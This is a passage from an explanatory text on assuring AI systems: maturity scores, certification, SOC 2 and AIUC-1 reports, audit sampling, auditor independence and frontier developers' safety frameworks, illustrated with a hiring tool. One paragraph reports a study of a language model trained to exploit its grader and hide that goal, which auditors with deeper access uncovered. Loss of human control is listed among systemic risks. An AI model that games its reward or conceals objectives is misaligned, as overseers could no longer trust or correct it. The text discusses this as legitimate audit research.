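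Naik and colleagues deal with unknowns by reporting a range, which shows how much the missing evidence matters. The employer could do the same. If 50 statements average 3.2 and the other nine are unknown, the overall average is 3.2 when the assessors ignore the nine and 2.9 when they give each one the lowest score.

Assessors should agree on a list of evidence before they start scoring. Naik and colleagues had language models judge 30 public AI agents from their code and documentation. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents got the same result, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the models saw. Human assessors may behave differently, but if only one of two assessors has read the incident log, a disagreement between them will be hard to interpret.

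The assessors should also record how strong the evidence is. Naik and colleagues grade this separately from the rating, on a scale that runs from documentation, through code and recorded runs, to independent tests. The employer could note beside each score whether it rests on a written procedure, dated results or an outsider's check.

The employer asks an internal auditor and an outside consultant to score the statements separately. The guidelines explain coverage only for whole topics, so for a single statement the two have to decide what it means. Here are their invented ratings for the statement on regularly evaluating and documenting bias:

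| | Internal auditor | Outside consultant | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medium: nothing on age or disability | High: every group the New York rules name, plus career breaks | Medium |
| Robustness | Medium: nobody updated the inventory for version 4.3 | High: monthly checks, and a quick response in October | High |
| Input diversity | Low: nobody consulted applicants | Medium: the vendor and the bias auditor contributed | Low |
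| Score | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Both assessors had the same records, and neither made an obvious mistake. They reconcile their scores by going back to the wording and the evidence. The statement is about bias in general, so covering only the groups in New York's rules is not enough for a high rating on coverage. The outdated inventory was a failure, but it falls under another statement. The vendor and the auditor are both paid to be involved, so their contributions don't make up for the absence of applicants.

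The agreed score of 3 happens to equal the average of 2 and 4, but the assessors now have reasons for it. They should keep the original scores in the report so that readers can see the two-point gap and realise that a third assessor might well have chosen differently.

The employer then sets targets, which need not be 5 for everything. MITRE (2024) refers to "necessary and appropriate target levels", and a company that uses AI only to sort invoices has little reason to pay for the highest level. The employer wants a 4 for the statement on bias by June 2027, which requires two more points. It could get them by testing for age and disability bias and by consulting some applicants and staff representatives. The head of recruitment becomes responsible for both. The next bias audit is a legal duty, so it does not belong on the list of targets.

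### Why a good average can hide a breach

Consider two other employers that use the same tool in New York City:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 4 | 3 |
| Map | 3 | 3 |
| Measure | 2 | 3 |
| Manage | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Latest bias audit | March 2025 | June 2026 |
| Local Law 144's audit rule in November 2026 | Broken | Met |

Firm A has an ethics committee, clear policies and well-trained managers, but it kept using the tool after its bias audit lapsed. The law requires an independent audit every year, however good the firm's governance is.

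Taking the lowest score instead of the average would separate the two firms, with 2 for Firm A and 3 for Firm B, but it would not settle the legal question. A firm could score 2 for measuring risk because it ignores environmental impacts and explains its models badly, yet have a valid bias audit. A high score can also hide a breach. The topic of measuring risk contains 13 statements, so a firm that scored 5 on twelve of them and 1 on bias would average 4.7.

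Even a score of 5 for the statement on bias would not show that a company complies with the law, because the score measures how well the company does something, while the law sets a minimum that it either meets or does not. A company might test its tool every week, consult applicants and civil rights groups, and give its own data scientists all the resources they need, but it still breaks the law if no independent auditor has examined the tool.

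Part of the solution is to map the statements to legal duties and record a separate yes or no for each duty. The references to NIST items make this easier, because other documents already connect those items to ISO clauses. The CMMI Institute sells comparable mappings from its practices to ISO/IEC 42001. For the employer, part of the result might look like this:

| Statement in the questionnaire | Score | Linked duty | Met in November 2026? |
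|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates and documents bias | 3 | Local Law 144: independent audit within the past year | Yes, until 13 February 2027 |
| Keeps the system in an inventory | 2 | Local Law 144: publish the date it began using the tool | Yes |
| Documents limits and human oversight | 3 | AI Act, Article 26: competent, trained people oversee the tool | Duty not yet in force |
| No matching statement | – | Local Law 144: tell candidates about the tool in advance | Yes |

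The last row shows why the fix is only partial. A questionnaire based on a voluntary framework will miss some legal duties, so someone has to check the law for duties it leaves out. The mapping also goes out of date: one drawn up in early 2026 would give the wrong start date for the AI Act's rules on hiring tools, because the EU postponed those rules in July.

An organisation can also build minimum requirements into the score. Naik and colleagues, for example, do not let an agent reach a higher level until it meets certain safety conditions, however many points it has earned elsewhere. An employer could similarly cap the score of any unit with an unmet legal duty at 1. This would stop Firm A from advertising its 3.0, but a reader would still need the list of duties to find out which were unmet. Naik and colleagues also warn against using their levels as evidence of compliance.

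### What surveys of maturity report

Reuel and colleagues used their model to survey 1,000 companies, in what they describe as one of the most extensive surveys on the subject. Consultancies also run surveys, including PwC (2025) and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Their results look very different:

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues, policies | February–March 2024 | Senior executives at 1,000 large companies | 72% in the top two of five levels |
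| Reuel and colleagues, safeguards | Same survey | Same executives | 7% in the top two of five levels |
| PwC | 2025 | 310 US business leaders | 61% in the top two stages |
| McKinsey | December 2025–January 2026 | People responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | Average of 2.3 on a four-level scale |

The 72% and 7% figures both come from the same executives at the same companies. Reuel and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between planning and execution, and warn that companies may appear better prepared than they are. They are probably right that policies are easier to produce than working safeguards. But the scoring exaggerates the gap because it gave points for half-finished policies but not for half-finished safeguards.

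The sample excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million and those that neither identified AI risks nor expected regulation within five years. Only 29% of respondents named discrimination and fairness as a relevant risk. For the other 71%, the operational score does not cover bias safeguards, so it would be of little use to someone investigating hiring tools.

The average score in McKinsey's survey rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Organisations at level 2 are still integrating their practices, and those at level 3 have all the necessary ones in place. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives figures from the same survey, which HAI and McKinsey ran together, so it does not independently confirm the rise. Averages in 2026 ranged from 2.2 in North America and Latin America to 2.5 in the Asia-Pacific region, though nobody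 from China took part. Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, governance or the control of AI agents.

The control of agents was a new dimension in 2026. Luget, Asaftei and colleagues reported the previous edition, which had only four dimensions, in *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. The rise therefore comes from comparing two somewhat different measures. If the new dimension scored below the others, as McKinsey's account suggests, the improvement on the old dimensions alone might be larger.

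McKinsey also found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. But the survey measures governance, among other things, so appointing an owner may by itself raise an organisation's score.

All these figures come from people describing their own organisations. A senior executive may not know whether recruiters read the applications at the bottom of the list, and someone who runs the AI governance programme has a reason to describe it favourably. Reuel and colleagues kept answers anonymous and screened out suspiciously fast or uniform ones, but they acknowledge that respondents may still have given the answers they thought looked best.

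A 2021 survey by the consultancy BCG found that 55% of respondents overrated the maturity of their responsible AI programmes, according to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*. BCG's own judgement of how mature the programmes were is open to question. The firms behind several of these surveys also sell advice on AI, so they benefit if executives conclude that their programmes need more work.

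Companies look worse in public records. Dotan and colleagues cite earlier research on large companies' disclosures in 2022. It found that 76% reported ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy on the subject, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping an incident log. Some companies surely kept logs without disclosing them, so 2% is an underestimate. Still, a company that claims to be at an advanced level should be able to produce an incident log when a customer asks.

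### Whether the scores are valid

A score is of little use to an outsider if another competent assessor would give a very different one. Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" between assessors who use their guidelines, because assessors may disagree about what counts as evidence or how much of it justifies a high rating. They consider some subjectivity useful because the aim is to start a reasoned discussion inside the organisation. That is a fair defence of a planning tool, but a weak one when a vendor uses its score in sales material. They published the model without measuring how closely assessors agree, and planned to study how groups of assessors use it.

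Naik and colleagues examined newer maturity, readiness and governance models for AI agents, and found none that reported how far assessors agreed on its levels. They did find such a check in the neighbouring field of software security. The developers of the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that rates the security of open-source software, reported how far human reviewers agreed when they checked its results by hand.

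A pilot of CMMI AIM evaluated three organisations before the model's launch in June 2026. One of them, IBM Consulting, also sponsored the group that wrote the AI content. According to ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*, the pilot helped validate that appraisers can apply the model "reliably and consistently" across industries, but the announcement gives no figures to support this. Trained appraisers and a fixed method may well produce more consistent results than a questionnaire that anyone can fill in, but ISACA would need to publish repeat appraisals of the same organisation to show this.

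Naik and colleagues did measure agreement for their own maturity model, and their result of 27 out of 30 is encouraging. But all the judges belonged to one family of language models, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. The researchers also set the thresholds themselves, revised some rules after seeing early results, and had not yet compared the levels with expert opinion or with how the agents performed.

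Dotan and colleagues did not test whether organisations with higher scores cause less harm, and their questionnaire deliberately leaves out results. They argue that fairness depends so much on context that each organisation should decide how to measure it. They admit that an organisation could therefore score well while its systems treat people badly.

In McKinsey's survey, average maturity rose between the two editions, but the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at about 8%. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, according to Stanford HAI. These figures do not show that maturity is useless, because 8% of 500 is only about 40 organisations and companies were also using AI more widely.

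Incident counts are a poor test because better monitoring finds more incidents. An employer that installed version 4.3 of the scoring tool and never compared applicants' scores would have reported no incidents. A fairer test would compare outcomes that an outsider measures the same way at every company in the study, such as impact ratios calculated by a single auditor.

Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* links good practice to 39% lower incident costs and 18% less severe damage. Infosys sells AI services and was one of the three organisations in the CMMI AIM pilot. Even if the figures are accurate, companies with good AI practices may also have better security, more money and more experienced staff, any of which could limit the damage.

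*The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a five-level governance model for AI agents whose developers used simulations to link higher maturity to fewer incidents. It also notes that such models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely people have adopted them, but not whether they are the right activities.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reports a simulation whose results depended heavily on its design. An organisation had to pass every indicator to reach a level. Over 1,000 simulated runs, organisations that used the paper's own governance method reached level 2 in 18.5% to 21.1% of cases, depending on their size. Those that used a light version of the NIST framework never did. But the simulation defined the light version in a way that guaranteed it would fail certain indicators, including one on minimising health data. The result shows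 that the scoring rule can tell the simulated methods apart, but not whether real hospitals with higher scores harm fewer patients.

Maturity models have been used for much longer in software and security than in AI, and the standards for process assessment in those fields require results to be objective and repeatable. Even strong evidence that the CMMI maturity model improves software would only partly apply to AI. A software team can count the defects that customers report after each release and compare the count with its maturity level. But an employer that screens applicants with AI can't count unfair rejections in the same way, because most applicants never learn why they were turned down.

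Until someone tests these links directly, a customer can learn more from the individual scores and the evidence behind them than from the overall level. The reporting rules Naik and colleagues set for their own model are a good basis for requesting this information. Under those rules, every result must come with its range, date, the strength of the evidence, and whether the assessor was the developer, a customer or an independent party. A result also lapses when a new version comes out.

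## Hiring an outside auditor or certifier

A vendor can have good maturity scores, test reports and a complete technical file that nobody outside the company has looked at. A customer that wants independent evidence can ask the vendor to hire an outsider. This usually produces a certificate for the vendor's management system, an accountant's attestation report on its controls, or a technical audit of the tool itself.

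| | Management system certificate | Accountant's attestation report | Technical audit of one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Whether the vendor runs its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires | Whether the vendor's stated controls are well designed and, in some reports, whether they worked over a set period | How one version of the tool behaves |
| Main evidence | Interviews and records | Records of each control | The tool's outputs, sometimes its data and code |
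| What the customer receives | A short certificate | A detailed, confidential report | Whatever the contract allows |
| What it leaves out | Whether the scores are fair | Risks that the stated controls do not address, often including bias | Later versions, and how the vendor works in general |
| Who checks the outsider | An accreditation body | Other accountants and state licensing boards | Usually nobody |

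The employer in the example mainly wants to know whether the scoring tool treats its applicants fairly, so a technical audit would help it most. A certificate is more useful to a customer that signs a multi-year contract, because the vendor will release versions that no technical auditor has seen. None of these opinions replaces the bias audit that New York City requires or the conformity assessment under the AI Act, though one firm may sell several of these services.

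### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Suppose the vendor applies for a certificate in early 2027. It first agrees with the certifier on a scope statement, which lists the activities, products and sites the certificate will cover. "Design, release and support of applicant scoring software at the Chicago office" includes the scoring tool but leaves out the chatbot that answers applicants' questions. A vendor could keep a troublesome product out of scope and still display the certificate on its home page, so the employer should check that the scope covers the product in its contract. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, because two certified vendors may have chosen different controls.

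Certifiers do the first audit in two stages. In stage one, the auditor checks whether the vendor is ready, mostly by reading documents such as the risk criteria, risk register, impact assessments and minutes of management reviews. If the vendor has never done an internal audit, the auditor will point this out, and the vendor can arrange one before stage two.

In stage two, the auditor interviews staff and traces samples through the records to see how the work is done in practice. She might pick version 4.2, ask for its sign-off, trace it back to test T-14 and risk R-14, and then ask the head of product how he arrived at a likelihood of 2. She would not normally run the tool on new applications. The audit may well miss a poorly designed test if the vendor's staff follow the procedure and document it.

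When the auditor finds that the vendor has not met a requirement, she records a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works at all, for example because nobody has assessed any risks for a year. A minor one is a more isolated lapse, though several lapses of the same kind can add up to a major nonconformity. Here is an invented minor one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
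| Requirement | Clause 8.2: assess risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur |
| Evidence | Version 4.3 had a new CV reader. The register shows no new assessment of R-14 before release |
| Grade | Minor; the vendor had reassessed its risks for the five other releases in the sample |
| Correction | The vendor reassessed R-14 for version 4.3 on 12 October 2026 |
| Cause | The release checklist asks about changes to the model, but not to the software that feeds it |
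| Corrective action | Add the missing question; the head of product answers it before each sign-off |
| Follow-up | Auditor samples new releases at the next visit |

The certifier must verify that the vendor has fixed any major nonconformity before granting the certificate. For a minor one, the certifier can accept a credible plan to fix it. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

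The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit. This audit is shorter than the first and covers only part of the system, including earlier nonconformities, complaints and changes. The employer used version 4.3 for three weeks, which could have fallen between two visits. An auditor would learn of the fault later only if the vendor had logged it or the auditor had asked to see customers' complaints.

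### Who checks the certifier

Any firm can issue a certificate, so accreditation bodies assess certifiers' competence and impartiality to help customers identify the competent ones. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists what a certifier must follow: general requirements for certifying management systems, one of ANAB's own rules, ISO/IEC 42001 itself and ISO/IEC 42006.

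ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general requirements for certifiers and, among other things, bars them from advising a client on the management system they will audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI because, according to ISO, auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles it. BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* says that the standard describes the expertise each role needs. For the scoring tool, at least one person on the audit team should understand why testing the model for bias on the data used to build it proves little.

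BSI says that certifiers must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to provide "accreditation" to ISO/IEC 42001, though the correct term is certification. The two terms are often confused in sales material. A customer can check a certifier's accreditation in the accreditation body's directory. The entry should list ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier may be accredited only for information security.

Certifiers were working before these rules existed. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited the accounting firm Sensiba in May 2025, according to Sensiba. A customer with a certificate from that period can ask whether the certifier has since moved to the new rules.

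Accreditation does not remove the conflict of interest in paid assessments, since the accreditation body ANAB also charges the certifiers it accredits. But an accreditation body that lost its reputation would harm all its clients at once, so it has a stronger reason to be strict than a certifier has with a single client.

### Accountants' reports and AIUC-1

SOC 2, one of the System and Organization Controls reports, is the attestation report that technology customers ask for most often. Certified public accountants produce it under the standards of their professional body, the AICPA. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* explains that a SOC 2 report can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor describes its system and controls, and the accountant tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type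 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures.

A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as the Journal of Accountancy podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out, and accountants do not use the word "compliance" in these examinations. The employer could learn from the report whether the vendor restricts access to applicants' CVs, but the report would probably contain nothing about how women score. Even a report that covers "processing integrity" would not establish that the tool is fair, because a tool can process every CV completely and accurately and still mark down people with career breaks.

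The AICPA is revising the criteria behind SOC 2 reports, and the public can comment on its draft until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

An accountant can also report on a narrower claim, such as that every release in 2026 had a bias test. The customer should check what kind of engagement the vendor paid for. In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence for a positive opinion. A review involves less work and gives less assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out steps that the client has accepted and reports the findings without giving an opinion. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that many firms already offer AI services, from impact assessments to tests of whether a model meets set criteria.

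AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it focuses on agents because their wrong actions can spread through connected systems, whereas engineers can correct a static model when they retrain it. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November, so the auditors have little experience with the standard.

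In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the agent and quarterly retests. In principle this fills an important gap, because the retests check how the agent behaves, while SOC 2 auditors examine controls. It is too early to know whether the combination finds faults that either would miss alone.

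The security writer Zeltser recommends reading an AIUC-1 certificate with care. The certificate covers the agent, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around it. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and effects on society, so a customer should ask what the auditor tested. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, and the customer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results. In the example, the vendor's chatbot is the more likely candidate for AIUC-1, but a certificate for the chatbot would not cover the score used to decide who gets an interview.

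### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely check every record. They check a sample and, if they find no failures, report that they found none. A larger sample makes that finding more reassuring.

Suppose recruiters must write down a reason whenever they overrule the tool's score. In a year they overruled it 2,000 times and forgot the reason in 100 cases, a failure rate of 5%. An auditor picks 25 of the cases at random. Each has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that all 25 are in order is:

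0.95 × 0.95 × … (25 times) = 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

The auditor therefore has a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong. More generally, if a control fails in a proportion *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* records shows no failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the sample is a small part of the total. To bring that probability below 5% when *p* is 5%, the auditor needs at least 59 records (log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4).

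| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 5 records | In 25 records | In 59 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |

An auditor can also reverse the calculation to estimate the failure rate from a sample. If she finds no failures in 25 records, she can rule out a failure rate above about 11% with 95% confidence, but she can't rule out lower rates. If she finds one, the observed rate is 4%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 20%.

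A failure rate of 5% may be tolerable if the failure is a missing note. The customer may want a much larger sample for a control that stops the tool from wrongly rejecting people, because 5% of 2,000 cases is 100 people.

Sampling sometimes makes no sense. If a vendor had twelve releases in a year and one lacked a bias test, an auditor who picked five at random would miss that release 58% of the time. Checking all twelve would take little longer.

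Failures also tend to cluster, so the choice of dates matters. An auditor who took her records from January to June 2026 could not have found the fault in version 4.3, however many she read. Even if applications were spread evenly over a whole year, a random sample of 25 would have a 23% chance of including none from those three weeks. The formula does not work if the vendor picks the records. The report should give the total number of records, the number sampled, who chose them and how, and what the auditor did about each failure.

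### How much access an auditor needs

Technical auditors can test a tool as often as they like, so sampling is less of a problem for them. They depend more on what the vendor lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. For the scoring tool, they would work out like this:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What she could learn about version 4.3 |
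|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | An uploaded CV with a career break scores lower than the same CV without one, if she thinks of trying it |
| White-box | The model's internal workings | Employment dates affect the score |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the vendor's own test results | The new CV reader passes on employment dates, and test T-14 never covered uploaded CVs |

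Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system will miss problems that they could find with more access. White-box access lets them attack a model more effectively, study how it reaches its outputs and retrain it to see what it is capable of. Background documents help them decide what to test. Companies worry about leaks, so the paper proposes safeguards such as secure facilities and legal agreements. It also recommends that auditors always state what access they had, because finding no problems in a few hundred queries is much weaker evidence than finding none after reading the code.

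*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Auditors can query the system repeatedly, test it on new cases and use the same methods for any kind of model. Black-box access also poses less risk to the company than fuller access. The paper does not claim that black-box access is always enough, and it leaves open when auditors need more.

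Marks and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, tested the question in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that had graded its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data and found the objective, while the fourth could only query the model and did not find it. One failed team is weak evidence, and a language model with a secret objective is much harder to audit than a tool that scores CVs. Still, the result supports Casper and colleagues' main point.

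A hiring tool's auditor may learn most of what she needs from documents, which the vendor can share more easily than the model. The release notes for version 4.3, for example, would have led her to the CV reader. She also needs some proof that the version she tested is the one customers use. An employer can help by writing a right of access into its contract before it buys the tool, when the vendor has the most reason to agree.

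### What studies of auditors have found

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) published an early survey of algorithm auditing. They identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in the work, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found no widely used standards, which made it hard to verify a claim that a system had been audited. They recommended audits against clear criteria, disclosure of the main findings, a role for the people a system could harm, and possibly accreditation of auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 now partly meets the recommendation on accreditation, but it covers only audits of management systems, and an auditor of a single hiring tool still needs no licence.

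Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. The audits they describe follow stages similar to those of financial audits, but auditors rarely involve the people affected or measure whether the audit achieved anything, and the audits rarely lead to a public report. Auditors focused on bias, privacy and explainability, and struggled with missing data and unclear rules.

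New York City's law made audits compulsory, but Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Auditing Work* that it had not created an effective auditing regime. They interviewed 16 experts and practitioners there for the study, a companion to the Cornell students' search for published audits. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The city bars auditors with certain ties to the client but does not require any qualifications.

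All three studies rely heavily on accounts from people in the auditing trade, and they predate both ISO/IEC 42006 and AIUC-1. They are better at explaining why audits might be weak than at showing how often audits are wrong. Measuring the error rate would require giving several auditors the same flawed tool and counting how many found the flaw.

### Who pays, and for what

The audited company normally chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope for more work next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group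 of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that payment alone caused the problem. Emissions are also easier to recheck than fairness. But the remedy could also work for AI. Several employers that use the same tool could jointly choose and pay an auditor, and a second auditor could repeat a few of the tests.

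Defenders of client-paid audits usually point out that clients also pay financial auditors, who work under independence rules and have licences and reputations to lose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that assessors must demonstrate their independence by disclosing commercial ties, using defined criteria and submitting to outside quality review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would help established firms like it against smaller rivals. The argument is still sound, and it applies to the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out.

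Desai's other concern is that customers can mistake an honest audit of a narrow question for approval of the whole system. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of a hiring tool made by pymetrics, a start-up that used games to recommend job candidates. Researchers from Northeastern University examined the tool's code and data. The company paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. The researchers had unusually good access, published their method and found that the tool enforced the four-fifths rule as the company claimed. They did not set out to test whether people who did well at the games would do well in the job, but an employer that read only "independently audited" could easily assume that they had.

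Critics call the misuse of audit results "audit washing". *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) warns that a weak or vaguely defined audit can give false assurance and hide the harm it should expose. Others reply that a narrow audit is better than none, that companies often fix problems quietly while preparing for one, and that requiring complete audits would make them too expensive for small firms.

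The reply works for readers who can see what the auditor did. Under SOC 2, only specified parties receive the report, and for ISO/IEC 42001 the public usually sees only the certificate. An applicant who sees the logo on the vendor's website cannot find out that the auditor did not examine any scores. By contrast, outsiders could find the serious faults in New York's summaries because those were published.

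### Ready-made reports

Pressure on price and speed can weaken an audit even when the rules are good. Dozens of companies now sell software that collects evidence for SOC 2 examinations, for instance by connecting directly to a client's systems. Accountants quoted in *Promises of 'fast and easy'* welcome the software but object to some sellers' promises of results within weeks or even hours. Most of these sellers are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of small firms that do. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, describes some reports as "exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". The sellers answer that they make SOC 2 cheaper and easier to obtain. The accountants compete with these networks, so their complaints warrant some caution.

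The dispute drew much wider attention in spring 2026 because of Delve, a start-up that uses AI to automate compliance work. An anonymous former client alleged that Delve had generated fake compliance reports and relied on US auditors that were shells for foreign certification mills, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's founders deny this and called the allegations a smear campaign built on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that co-founder Selin Kocalar said in January 2026 that Delve had over 1,000 customers, so the dispute could matter to many companies that rely on those customers' reports.

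These are allegations from an anonymous source, and The Tech reports no finding by a court or regulator. The AICPA says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous claims about a compliance vendor it does not name. It says it will take action against members who broke professional standards and refer unlicensed firms to the authorities.

Most auditors reuse their wording, so similar reports are not in themselves a sign of fraud, but it can be hard to tell a shared format from a copied conclusion. Accounting firms already check for this through peer review, in which one firm's accountants examine another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026 for reviewers, who often need to examine more than one file. Where deadlines look unrealistic, they may select about five SOC 2 engagements led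 by different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients, the work does not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its completed work.

The employer can do some of the checking itself before it relies on a report. It can look up the accountant's licence and ask for the latest peer review result. It can also check whether the tests fit the product. A report on a hiring tool should mention applicants' CVs, and one that refers only to "customer records" may have been adapted from a report on something else. If two of the employer's suppliers used the same auditor, it can compare their reports.

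## What developers of the most capable models must show

The chatbot in the vendor's product runs on another company's general-purpose model. That company may well be a frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most capable models. A frontier developer has to answer questions that a bias audit does not cover, such as whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act calls such dangers systemic risks. They stem from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through every product built on them.

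Developers of the most capable models test what a model can do before they release it, and use the results to argue what might happen outside the laboratory. An auditor of a tool that scores job applicants can count how many women got an interview, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and waiting for one would be dangerous. Developers run most of the tests themselves because only they have the unreleased model and the version without safeguards. They keep some details private because a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker.

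| Document | What it should show | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which abilities would make a model too dangerous, and what the developer will do about them | Authorities; the public, sometimes in summary |
| Model report | How one model measures up to the framework | Authorities; the public, often in summary |
| Outside evaluation | Whether independent testers reach similar results | The developer; others if it or the testers publish |
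| Incident report | What went wrong and why | Authorities; the public if the developer publishes |

### The safety framework

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes these documents in most detail. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet their duties under the AI Act. They can show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

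The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, according to Kroet (2025). The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 by February 2026. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it said went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, so it has to justify its own methods.

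Signatories must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. For cyberattacks, a developer might set the first tier at finding known flaws in software, the second at finding new ones, and the third at breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. The framework then sets out the safeguards that each tier requires and when the developer expects to reach the next tier.

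The developer must finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least every 12 months, it must also reassess whether the framework's measures are adequate and whether staff followed them. Auditors draw a similar distinction between a control's design and its operation.

The developer chooses the tiers, the tests and the safety margin, so it could set a limit that its next model will stay well within. A reader can look for signs of this by comparing versions of the developer's framework, because the Code requires a dated changelog with reasons. A developer that raised a limit a month before a model would have crossed it needs a good explanation. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follows the Code's structure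 closely, so a reader can compare a developer's framework with it to find omissions.

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

The framework must also describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 of the Code divides the work into four responsibilities, and presumes that a company has met the measure if it assigns them all in this way:

| Responsibility | Work | Who holds it |
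|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and responds to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helps with risk assessments and checks them | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
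| Assurance | Tells the board whether the process is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation matters most shortly before a launch, when the head of product wants to release the model and someone else must be able to object. A checker could ask for the minutes of the last three release decisions and see whether the chief risk officer ever delayed one. The Code also requires the board to monitor whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing time, for example, a risk team cannot run its tests.

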